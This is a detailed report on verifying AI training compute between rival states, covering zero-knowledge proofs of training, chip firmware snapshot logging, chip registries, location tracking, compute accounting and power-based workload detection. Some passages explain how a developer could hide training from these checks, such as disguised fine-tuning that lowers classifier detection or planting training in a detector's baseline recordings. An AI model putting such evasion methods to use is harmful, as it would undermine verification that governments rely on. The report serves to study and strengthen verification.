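The design is still a long way from a working facility. Three different computers must get identical results from the same computation, so it depends on the deterministic execution described in the previous section. It also depends on guards, cameras and sensors to prevent tampering and hidden transmissions. The draft does not specify how to install the equipment securely, or how to supply power and load new software without creating a leak. Its author wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months using existing parts, but nobody has shown that this is achievable.

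### Proofs that keep the secrets at home

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to put the plaintext in a shared facility. They let a prover show that it knows a secret *w* for which a public computation C, given a public input *x*, produces a stated result, C(*x*, *w*) = *y*. The verifier learns nothing about *w* beyond what *x* and *y* already imply. For a training step, *x* could be the hashes of a batch and of the checkpoints before and after it, and *w* would be the batch and checkpoints themselves. The result *y* would be "yes", which C returns only if the items match their hashes and the update rule turns the first checkpoint into the second.

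To make the proof, software translates the computation into equations called constraints, such as *a* × *b* = *c* for a multiplication. The prover commits to the values of all the variables. The software then combines the equations so that one false equation would almost certainly make a few randomly chosen checks fail, and adds random numbers to hide the values. The verifier only has to do those checks. The prover does far more work than the original computation took, because it must encode and commit to every step.

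Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compared existing systems in June 2026. zkDL proves the training of image networks with tens of millions of weights. VeriLoRA works on much larger models, but only for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. ZKML and zkLLM cover only inference.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
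|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One run of a finished model | 81 million weights | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | One run of a finished model | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |

At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps would take 29 days on one Nvidia A100 chip. Pre-training would be harder to prove because it changes every weight and uses far larger batches. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times to training. At that rate, proving a 100-day run on the chips that performed it would take about 137,000 years.

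Another drawback is that most of these systems make the model's architecture public, because it determines the equations. They also work with whole numbers modulo a prime, whereas chips train with rounded floating-point numbers. A developer must therefore convert the model first, and the proof then covers a computation that the chips never performed. That may be enough to show that an answer came from a certain model, but a verifier of training wants to know what the chips did.

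Rounding also rules out a shortcut for checking a matrix product C = AB. A verifier could otherwise choose a random vector *r* and compare A(B*r*) with C*r*. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this test takes about 5,000 times less work than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong C would almost always fail it. But with floating-point numbers, the two calculations round differently, so a correct C would usually fail too.

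### A proposed proof of pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that these obstacles come from trying to prove the whole computation in converted form. In their design, the prover trains normally, commits to intermediate results as it goes, and later proves that a random sample of them is correct. The steps are:

1. **Commitment before training.** The prover writes a specification of one complete training step, including the layers, the number formats, the order of additions and the random seeds. It publishes H(H(specification) ∘ R(data) ∘ R(W₀)), where R is a Merkle root and W₀ is the starting weights. The verifier then picks random passages from the committed data, and the prover trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.

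2. **Hashes during training.** At every step, the chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of numbers in each layer, including its input and output. The prover publishes these in a chain in which each entry depends on the one before. Independent devices also hash the traffic between machines, because a prover could otherwise commit to a consistent record of a computation that never took place.

3. **A random challenge.** The verifier chooses a random seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. It reveals the seed only after the prover's record is final. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the prover must account for, so the prover can't predict the choice and the verifier can't change it.

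4. **A local re-run.** The prover loads the stored weights for the chosen step and repeats the relevant part on its own chips. This recovers the intermediate numbers, of which it had published only the hashes.

5. **The proof.** The prover feeds these numbers to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The program checks that each chosen number belongs to a published Merkle root and recomputes it from its inputs, using the same rounding as the chip. The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

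Most of the reduction in work comes from sampling. One large matrix multiplication in a 405-billion-weight model returns about 34 million numbers, and the program checks 4,605 of them, which cuts the work by a factor of about 7,300. Equations designed for floating-point arithmetic cut it by another factor of about 11. The sample would miss every error with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ if 1% of the numbers were wrong, but 63% of the time if one in 10,000 were wrong.

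The check on attention is weaker. Fast attention software never writes its intermediate results to the chip's main memory, so the prover can't hash them. The program must instead recompute each sampled output from much earlier in the computation, so the design samples only 500 attention outputs. If 1% of all attention outputs were wrong, the sample would miss every wrong one about 0.7% of the time.

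The verifier never sees the weights, the data or the specification, but it learns the number of layers and the model's rough size. It has to trust the cryptography, the public checking program and the devices on the network. The security analysis assumes that the prover hasn't tampered with those devices or colluded with whoever runs them. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore reduce, but don't eliminate, the hardware that a rival has to trust.

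### What the estimates rest on

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights), but they have not measured this added cost at that scale. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until around mid-2029.

Most of the overhead comes from deterministic execution, which the paper estimates from its eight-chip test of a 7-billion-weight model. The paper allows another 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing, assuming a better program than the current one, which adds 1.6% to 3.3%. Storage would cost little if the prover kept only the last 100 sets of weights, which would take up 81 terabytes. To let the verifier challenge any step of a 100,000-step run, the prover would have to store about 81 petabytes or be able to reconstruct each step exactly from less frequent checkpoints. These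 figures leave out the optimiser's running averages, which the prover also needs to repeat an update.

The cost of the proofs is even less certain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that each chip can process a million constraints per second, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. At that rate, proving one full step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. Their suggested programme for a $100 million run costs only $326,000 because it combines just ten full-step proofs with thousands of cheaper checks on single operations or layers. If 1% of the steps were false, ten random full-step proofs would have only a 10% chance of including one of them. The cheaper checks would test parts of many false steps, but each could easily miss a change confined to a few operations.

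A thousand full-step proofs would almost certainly include a false step in that case, but they would cost about $14 million, more than the whole estimated overhead. Even with that many proofs, a single false step among 100,000 would have a 99% chance of going undetected. The low cost and the strong detection rates therefore come from different sets of checks.

The estimate for a full step also covers only 2,048 tokens. At the usual six FLOP per weight per token, a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 405 billion weights processes about 16 trillion tokens, or more than 150 million per step if the run has 100,000 steps. Proving the update for an entire batch would take far more work, unless the verifier also sampled within the batch.

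Claims about total compute are much easier to check. A model wider than the specification allows would produce a Merkle tree of the wrong shape, and the network devices would record any extra training steps. If the prover trained on α times as much data as it had committed to, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the steps would use data outside the commitment, and *Q* random checks would all miss those steps with probability α^(−*Q*). Seven checks would have a 99% chance of catching a prover that had trained on twice the data it had committed to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

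However, the basic design fixes the starting weights without proving that they were random, so a prover could present weights from an undisclosed earlier run as a fresh start. Generating the weights from a public seed, as Choi and colleagues do, would prevent this, but the design does not yet include the exact rules needed to prove that the weights were generated this way.

Sampling can't establish that a particular kind of data was absent either. The prover could run a public classifier on random passages and prove what share it flagged. If it flagged none of 10,000 passages, the verifier could be 99% confident that it would flag less than 0.05% of the dataset. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens could still contain about 7 billion tokens of forbidden material, plus anything the classifier failed to recognise.

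The greatest technical risk is the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, which calculates the gradients, for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. Their first target is a model with a million weights, 405,000 times smaller than the one in their estimates. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Their paper's title says that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training "is possible", which is too strong because the design's central component doesn't exist yet.

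### What the design leaves out

The design covers only dense pre-training, in which every token passes through all of the model's weights. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. For such a model, the prover would also have to commit to the router's choices, including how it settled ties, and prove that training followed them.

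Reinforcement learning would need further proofs of how the model generated its attempts and how the reward program scored them. If the reward came from another model, that model's training would need its own proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed program can check the answers.

They also leave out training spread over several data centres, where different organisations may control the links between sites. They say all these cases could be added without a new design. But a protocol that can't yet handle them would leave much of current frontier training unverified.

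The last gap is the traffic between chips inside a server. These chips often work together on a single layer of the model, but the network devices record only traffic between servers, so there would be no independent record of what the chips exchange. Confidential-computing chips might one day hash this traffic themselves, but current ones lack the interface and the speed to do so.

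## Records kept by the chips themselves

Transcript checks cannot reveal a training run that the prover never declared. Records kept by the chips that did the training could reveal it, if the chips' owner could not prevent or alter those records.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes having each chip occasionally log a trace of what is in its memory. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to explain each trace with a training transcript. An owner hiding a training run would then have to reveal it, forge a transcript for it, or stop the chips from logging. The verifier relies on transcript checks to expose forgery and on physical inspection to expose tampering.

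### What a chip would log

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights into shards and place one on each chip. If they split a model with 405 billion weights evenly over 100 chips, each chip holds about four billion. After every gradient step, it has the latest values of its shard. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, should record them as follows:

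1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly freezes the chip.
2. It copies the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's own storage. This copy is a weight snapshot.
3. It computes a hash of the snapshot. It either stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
4. Later, an inspector reads the hash and asks the owner for the matching snapshot and for a transcript that leads to it.

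The moments must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just beforehand. The inspector takes away only the hash. The owner produces the snapshot and the transcript inside a trusted cluster, so neither leaves the owner's control.

The stored snapshot must match the hash to the last bit, but the re-run that tests the transcript can still allow for hardware noise.

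### Why one snapshot can identify a run

Even if the verifier looked at only one bit of each weight, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards, so two unrelated runs will not produce the same shard by accident. The settings, the random seed and the ordered data almost completely determine which shard a run produces. The verifier can learn nothing from the shard alone, not even how many other shards the model had, but can use it as a demanding test of any explanation the owner offers.

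An owner might claim that the snapshot shows random starting weights, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. Shavit would rule out both by requiring every run to generate its starting weights from a seed, as Choi and colleagues' protocol does.

The chips could also help show when the owner made its commitments. Before training, the owner would have the firmware log a hash of the settings and data. A snapshot later in the same log would show that this commitment came first.

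Since the verifier sees only one shard, a forger might keep that shard and invent the rest of the model around it. Shavit argues from intuition, without a proof, that this is probably as hard as forging a whole transcript. If the shard covers more than one layer, the forger needs a believable training history for those layers and for the neighbouring layers that supply their inputs and gradients. The scheme also shares every weakness of the transcript checks, because a forged transcript that passed them would also account for the snapshot.

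### Which memory, and which chips

Different training programs store the weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware has to find them first. It could also log the compiled program so that an inspector can later work out where the weights were. Or a server the verifier trusts could approve each program before the chip runs it, as Apple does for iPhone apps, though developers would find that much more intrusive. Baker and colleagues still listed finding the weights as an open problem in 2025, particularly when the owner has deliberately hidden where the model and data are.

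AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody has a simple way to tell it from training. Shavit accepts that some chips must be exempt from logging until someone finds one. The scheme would then show only that no forbidden run took place on the monitored chips, and a state that meant to cheat would use the others. He suggests that verifiers could press owners to open a growing share of their chips to monitoring.

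Chips that only run a finished model are easier to handle in principle, because the owner can show that model's transcript. But a cloud company that rents out chips does not have its customers' transcripts, so the customers would have to take part too. Small training runs also need transcripts, since a single shard could have come from a large run or a small one.

### How many chips to inspect

A large run uses many chips, and the verifier has to find only one of them. Let H be the threshold above which the rules apply, C the number of chips the prover owns, and *a* the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day. Doing H FLOP in T days takes at least H/(*a*T) chips, which is a share H/(*a*TC) of the stock. If each chip takes *r* snapshots a day on average, the probability that it takes none in *m* days is e^(−*rm*). The chance that inspecting one random chip exposes the run is therefore

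*x* = (H / *a*TC) × (1 − e^(−*rm*))

To catch the run with probability *p*, the verifier must inspect *s* chips in every period of *m* days, where

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *x*)] × (*m* / T)

One entry in Shavit's table covers a threshold of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, each chip can do 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a year-long run at the threshold needs 314 chips, or 0.314% of the stock. If chips log a snapshot every ten days on average and inspections happen every 30 days, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of having logged at least one snapshot. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run is therefore *x* = 0.00314 × 0.95 = 0.00298. For a 90% chance of detection, the verifier needs ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298), or about 771 inspections a year.

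The length of the run has little effect on the number of inspections. If the owner finished in 30 days, it would need 12 times as many chips for about a twelfth of the time, and the number would fall only to 758.

A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run is not evidence of a violation, because the owner could have stopped the run there. The formula therefore counts only the computation done after the run crossed the threshold. It guarantees the stated detection rate only for runs of at least 2H. The table applies the formula to larger stocks and to a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the other settings unchanged.

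| Threshold (FLOP) | H100-class chips | Guarantee starts at (FLOP) | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 100,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 771 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 10 million | 2 × 10²⁵ | 77,200 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10 million | 10²⁷ | 1,527 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 10 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3,056 |

With 1,527 inspections, a year-long run of 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be incriminating for only a third of its length, and the chance of catching it would be below 90%. A verifier who wants at least a 90% chance of catching any run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more has to halve H, as in the last row, which doubles the work.

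These are small numbers. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so two could cover the third row. His own example is harder because it assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that could be anywhere among them. Detecting it would take about 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Treating the world's chips as one stock also guards against collusion, in which a government has several companies each contribute a few chips to a shared run.

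Some of the assumptions favour the prover. The formula assumes that every chip works at its peak speed, but chips in a real run would be slower, so the run would need more of them and be easier to find. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the number of inspections would fall from 1,527 to about 610. Faster chips would raise it, and ten million chips three times as fast would require about 4,600 inspections.

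A 90% detection rate may also be too low. At that rate, a state whose gain from cheating was nine times its possible loss would break even on average. Raising the detection rate to 99% takes twice as many inspections, but that is still only about 3,050 a year in the third row.

The snapshots may be a greater burden than the inspections. The chips in a training run work in step, so if one stops, the others may have to wait. If 100,000 chips each took a snapshot every ten days on average, one would stop about every nine seconds. If each pause lasted a second and held up the whole run, the run would lose about 12% of its time. The verifier can halve this loss by halving the snapshot rate, which raises the number of inspections by only about a fifth, from 1,527 to 1,868.

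### What today's chips offer

Some features the scheme needs are already common because they protect chip owners and their customers against hackers. Secure boot makes a chip start only firmware the manufacturer has signed. Attestation lets the chip send a signed statement about the software it runs. Confidential computing isolates and encrypts a customer's work so that the machine's operator cannot read it, and uses attestation to show the customer that this protection is on.

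According to Nvidia, its monitoring service for data centres, Fleet Intelligence, uses attestation to check chips. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the chip. An Nvidia service compares them with reference values recorded when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns "pass" or "fail". The check runs daily or on demand. It works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100.

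Passing attestation means that the chip is genuine and has approved firmware. For Shavit's scheme, that firmware would also have to take snapshots, and the manufacturer would have to refuse to sign any version that didn't. The chip would have to reject versions signed before this rule existed. It would also have to attest regularly, so that an owner could not install the logging firmware just before an inspection. Nvidia has used signed firmware to restrict its customers before, by limiting cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips.

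Records kept by a chip are hard to protect because the owner has the chip in its own building for years. Shavit wrote in 2023 that hardware specialists generally expect that someone with unlimited physical access could defeat both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware. Baker and colleagues wrote in a 2025 working paper that chip-based verification faces severe security challenges and that engineers still have to develop tamper-proofing inside the chip.

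Remote attestation may be enough for a company that fears losing its licence, but checking a rival state requires physical inspection. The inspector checks that the chip's serial number matches the one the verifier picked at random, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads the log and looks for signs of tampering. A state that did not want foreign inspectors in its data centres could remove the storage from the chosen servers and send them to a neutral site.

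This works because most physical attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide, especially if the manufacturer has sealed the chip in tamper-evident packaging. The inspection formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognised only half of the altered chips, the verifier would need twice as many inspections. More inspections would not help if an attack left no trace, or if it gave the owner the chip's signing key, which the owner could use to write false logs.

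### Trusting the company that made the chip

The company that writes the firmware could build in a hidden way to switch off logging, and a government could ask it to do so. Shavit recognises this as a particular concern between powerful states. A Chinese verifier who relied on Nvidia's attestation would have to trust an American company's keys, firmware and checking service for accurate reports on American developers. An American verifier would have the same problem with chips made in China.

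One remedy is to publish the design of the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. Google's OpenTitan project has produced an open design, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use another, called Caliptra, in their chips. Outsiders can examine a published design for backdoors, but they also need to know that the factory built it faithfully. To check this, they would have to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The working draft on low-trust verification, which uses separate clusters for each side, assumes that rivals will not solve it soon.

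### Older chips and a register of owners

Random sampling requires a list of chips, so Shavit proposes an international directory of who owns each AI chip. Efficient training chips must be made at the 14-nanometre scale or below, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could do this. Monitors could count the chips these factories make, for example with cameras on key machines, and watch sales of lithography equipment for signs of an undeclared factory.

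Each batch would then have a recorded holder at every stage until the finished chip reached its owner, and whoever held a batch last would be responsible if it disappeared. Owners would report resales and damaged chips, and inspectors would check the entries. Many more sites cut and package chips than manufacture them, so secure transport between those stages matters too.

The directory would have to be very accurate. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, about 40,000 H100-class chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the directory covered ten million chips, leaving out 40,000 would be an error of only 0.4%, but those chips could carry out the entire forbidden run, and no number of inspections of listed chips would find it.

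Chips already in use make this monitoring harder. When Shavit wrote, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. He concludes that these chips set a lower limit on the size of run the scheme can detect, and expects them to matter less as newer chips outperform them. That is a reasonable hope for frontier runs, but the number of unmonitored chips grows every year that manufacturers sell chips without snapshot logging.

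### Replacing chips or adding to them

A government that wanted better records could require new chips or attach devices to existing ones. Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chip could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, because they can monitor its computations most directly. This would require designers to develop open, thoroughly vetted versions of secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and the leading manufacturers to adopt them. Owners might also have to replace chips that can't be secured.

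Under proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, a separate device next to the AI chip would do the checking. In the version Baker and colleagues discuss, the device intercepts the data passing between chips and checks it for differences from the declared work. Both sides could vet the device before installation, and its designers could concentrate on security because it wouldn't also have to be a fast AI chip. Operators could fit some versions to existing chips, even insecure ones, but the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip. Deciding from the traffic alone whether a cluster ran only its declared work is another unsolved problem.

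Hardware that can check a rule may also be able to enforce it, for instance by stopping a chip. Owners would worry about who controlled that power, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Manufacturers are aware of this worry, and when Nvidia first announced its monitoring service in December 2025, it stated that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

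### Tracking where chips are

The United States is already moving towards a partial register, though its purpose is to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act would make the Department of Commerce require security mechanisms for advanced AI chips that American companies export, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026, days after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports the vote and adds that the committee's text did not require manufacturers to build in location tracking or remote shut-off.

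That text gave the department a year to impose the requirement and a choice of about four mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits and checks that locate a chip by sending it signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a periodic audit, and recommends inspecting at random or at very short notice instead. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the objection is consistent with Shavit's reason for sampling at random.

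The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Anonymous sources told Eastland that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The expected version would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. It would cover only exported chips, so a Chinese verifier would learn nothing from it about chips in American data centres.

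Nvidia had belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, it announced that some AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the previously optional Fleet Intelligence service. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to confirm that the chips are still where they should be, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

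EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, since the network may have caused the delay. The chip must also sign its answer with a key that nobody can copy, or another computer could reply in its place. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations in an audit or when the tracking requirement takes effect, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

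### Location is not computation

A chip that stayed in the right building could spend a year on a secret training run and still pass every location check. Its location also doesn't show who is using it, because a company can rent computing power abroad without importing chips, as TecnoAndroid points out. The Commerce Department introduced separate rules on remote access in November 2026 for this reason.

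Nvidia's attestation would not reveal the secret run either, since it checks the chip's firmware and configuration, not the customer's program. Fleet Intelligence collects figures on utilisation and power, which indicate how hard a chip has been working but not on which model. The program that collects them runs on the owner's server, so an owner who wanted to deceive a rival could try to falsify them.

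## Accounting for all of a data centre's computation

If a verifier knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran, it can check whether the declared work adds up to all the computation the chips could have done. Researchers call this compute accounting. The verifier only has to notice unexplained chip time, not identify a secret training run.

### The balance

The two sides of the account are

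chips × time × peak speed × utilisation = declared work

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second a chip could do if its arithmetic circuits never stopped. Utilisation is the share of that speed a workload achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

The declared work comes from the training transcript. For a dense model, training takes about

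6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where parameters is the number of weights. Running the model on one token takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as much, which makes the other 4. The formula leaves out some smaller operations, such as part of attention.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose models let developers estimate their training compute in either of two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their average utilisation. The architecture method counts operations from the model's design, which gives the formula above for a dense language model. A developer needs only one estimate, which may be off by up to 30%, but a rival would want both, because only comparing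 them can reveal a gap between them.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, all 16,384 chips would do 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finish the pre-training in about 68 days.

Suppose a developer ran the same chips for the same 68 days, but its declared work implies a utilisation of only 35%. That would be ordinary for an honest run, but if the chips could have reached 40%, about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is unexplained. By the same formula, pre-training DeepSeek-V3, one of the best openly available models when it came out in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could therefore hide that entire run within an uncertainty of five percentage points.

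Reducing the uncertainty much further would be hard. Meta's own figures for utilisation ranged from 38% to 43%, depending on how it divided the work among its chips. For Llama 3.1, the Commission's 30% margin would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

### Checking DeepSeek's claim

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so its published figures show how the balance works on a claim from a rival state. In its technical report, DeepSeek said that pre-training V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 54 days. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market as a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With the later stages of training, the total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

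V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, but it uses only 37 billion for each token, so only those count. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip must then have averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is a believable 35% of the H800's peak for 16-bit numbers.

However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation was only 17%. A suspicious verifier could say that the chips had room for a second run of the same size. DeepSeek could reply that the chips spent that time waiting for data over slow connections. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

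The public dispute was mostly about computation outside the declared training run. In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, and critics called the $5.6 million figure misleading. Both figures could be right, because DeepSeek's report had said that its total left out earlier research and experiments. In the same 54 days, 50,000 chips could have supplied 24 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek declared for pre-training. The formula makes it believable that 2,048 chips trained V3 in 54 days, but it can't show what the other 48,000 chips were doing, if they existed.

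### Duplicated work

Nobody can read a chip's rate of computation from outside. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. They describe three ways to account for the computation despite this.

The simplest method is to count chip-hours and assume that the developer worked efficiently. In the example above, declared work of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation accounts for 23.4 million of the cluster's 26.7 million chip-hours. The developer must explain the other 3.3 million, which an honest developer with mediocre engineers might be unable to do. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a developer become more efficient, though this would mean giving technology to a rival.

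Another way is to estimate the number of operations from physical measurements such as power draw, but this estimate includes repeated work. Storing every intermediate result until the program needs it for the gradients takes a lot of memory, so many programs discard some results and compute them again. If a program repeats the whole forward calculation, the chips do 8 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6. A run like Llama 3.1's would then take 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the hardware, and a verifier would find 1.3 × 10²⁵ more than the declared 3.8 × 10²⁵.

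Engineers distinguish model FLOP, which count each operation once, from hardware FLOP, which also count repeated operations. An agreement could limit the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. It could also forbid repeated operations, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient.

The third way is to check that the physical signature of every chip-hour, such as its power use over time, matches that of a declared workload.

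All three assume that the declared work took as much computation as the developer says. A cheating developer would want to exaggerate that amount to cover the hidden work. The verifier can look for jobs declared twice, inspect the code for calculations whose results the program never uses, and reproduce intermediate values as well as final ones. Baker and colleagues think unused calculations would be the hardest of these to detect.

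### Power meters

Every operation takes energy, so the reading from a meter on a chip's power supply gives an upper bound on how many operations the chip could have done. The verifier can own the meter, and the developer's software can't change the reading.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how tightly power draw limits covert computation. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers that take more energy to process. The same amount of energy can perform very different amounts of work.

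Let *h* be the declared work as a share of everything the chip could have done at peak speed. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the lowest and highest energy that one declared operation might take, and *e*ₕ the lowest energy for a hidden one. The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could explain, so if the declared work took *e*₁ per operation when it might have taken *e*₂, the difference is available for hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. As a share of the chip's capacity, it can be at most the smaller of

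*h*(*e*₂ − *e*₁)/*e*ₕ + *b*  and  (1 − *h*)γ

Here *b* allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle, and γ is how many times faster the chip runs hidden operations than declared ones.

For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work on an A100, *e*₁ is 1.10 picojoules, *e*₂ is 2.19, *e*ₕ is 0.51, *b* is about 0.26 and γ is 2. The two limits meet at 1.16, when *h* is 0.42. In this worst case, the meter's reading is consistent with hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, and the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast.

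That is an upper bound, and real hardware may not be able to reach it, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed did hide 41%. When they let the verifier re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions and imposed all their other restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9% of capacity. If that bound applied to the Llama cluster, its operator could still hide up to 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 68 days. The measurements come from A100s in a laboratory, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that power meters are of little use for counting operations unless the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

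### Telling training from inference

Power readings may be more useful for identifying the kind of work being done. A training program repeatedly calculates gradients and updates the weights, which leaves a pattern in the current.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. From five seconds of current, their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, memory use and power, taken once a second. They reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. But a state could falsify these readings, as it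 could those that Fleet Intelligence collects.

Both classifiers rely on differences between training and inference, and both did worse when the researchers disguised the training. One kind of disguised fine-tuning reduced Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate to 43%, and a similar kind reduced Gargiulo and Kulp's to between 48% and 88%. A second test, which looks for each update of the weights, brought Gargiulo and Kulp's rate back to at least 98%.

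A verifier can learn what the declared work looks like and treat everything else as suspicious, which avoids having to guess in advance how other work might be disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a single H200. The detector learned only from recordings of an idle chip and of a chip running a small language model. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, usually within about three seconds.

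The method works only if the recordings contain nothing but the declared work. If a developer secretly trained a model while the verifier was recording, the detector would learn to accept training. In one test, about 90 seconds of training among 28 minutes of recordings was enough to make the detector miss one kind of hidden training, and no extra alarms revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the detector on known training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible.

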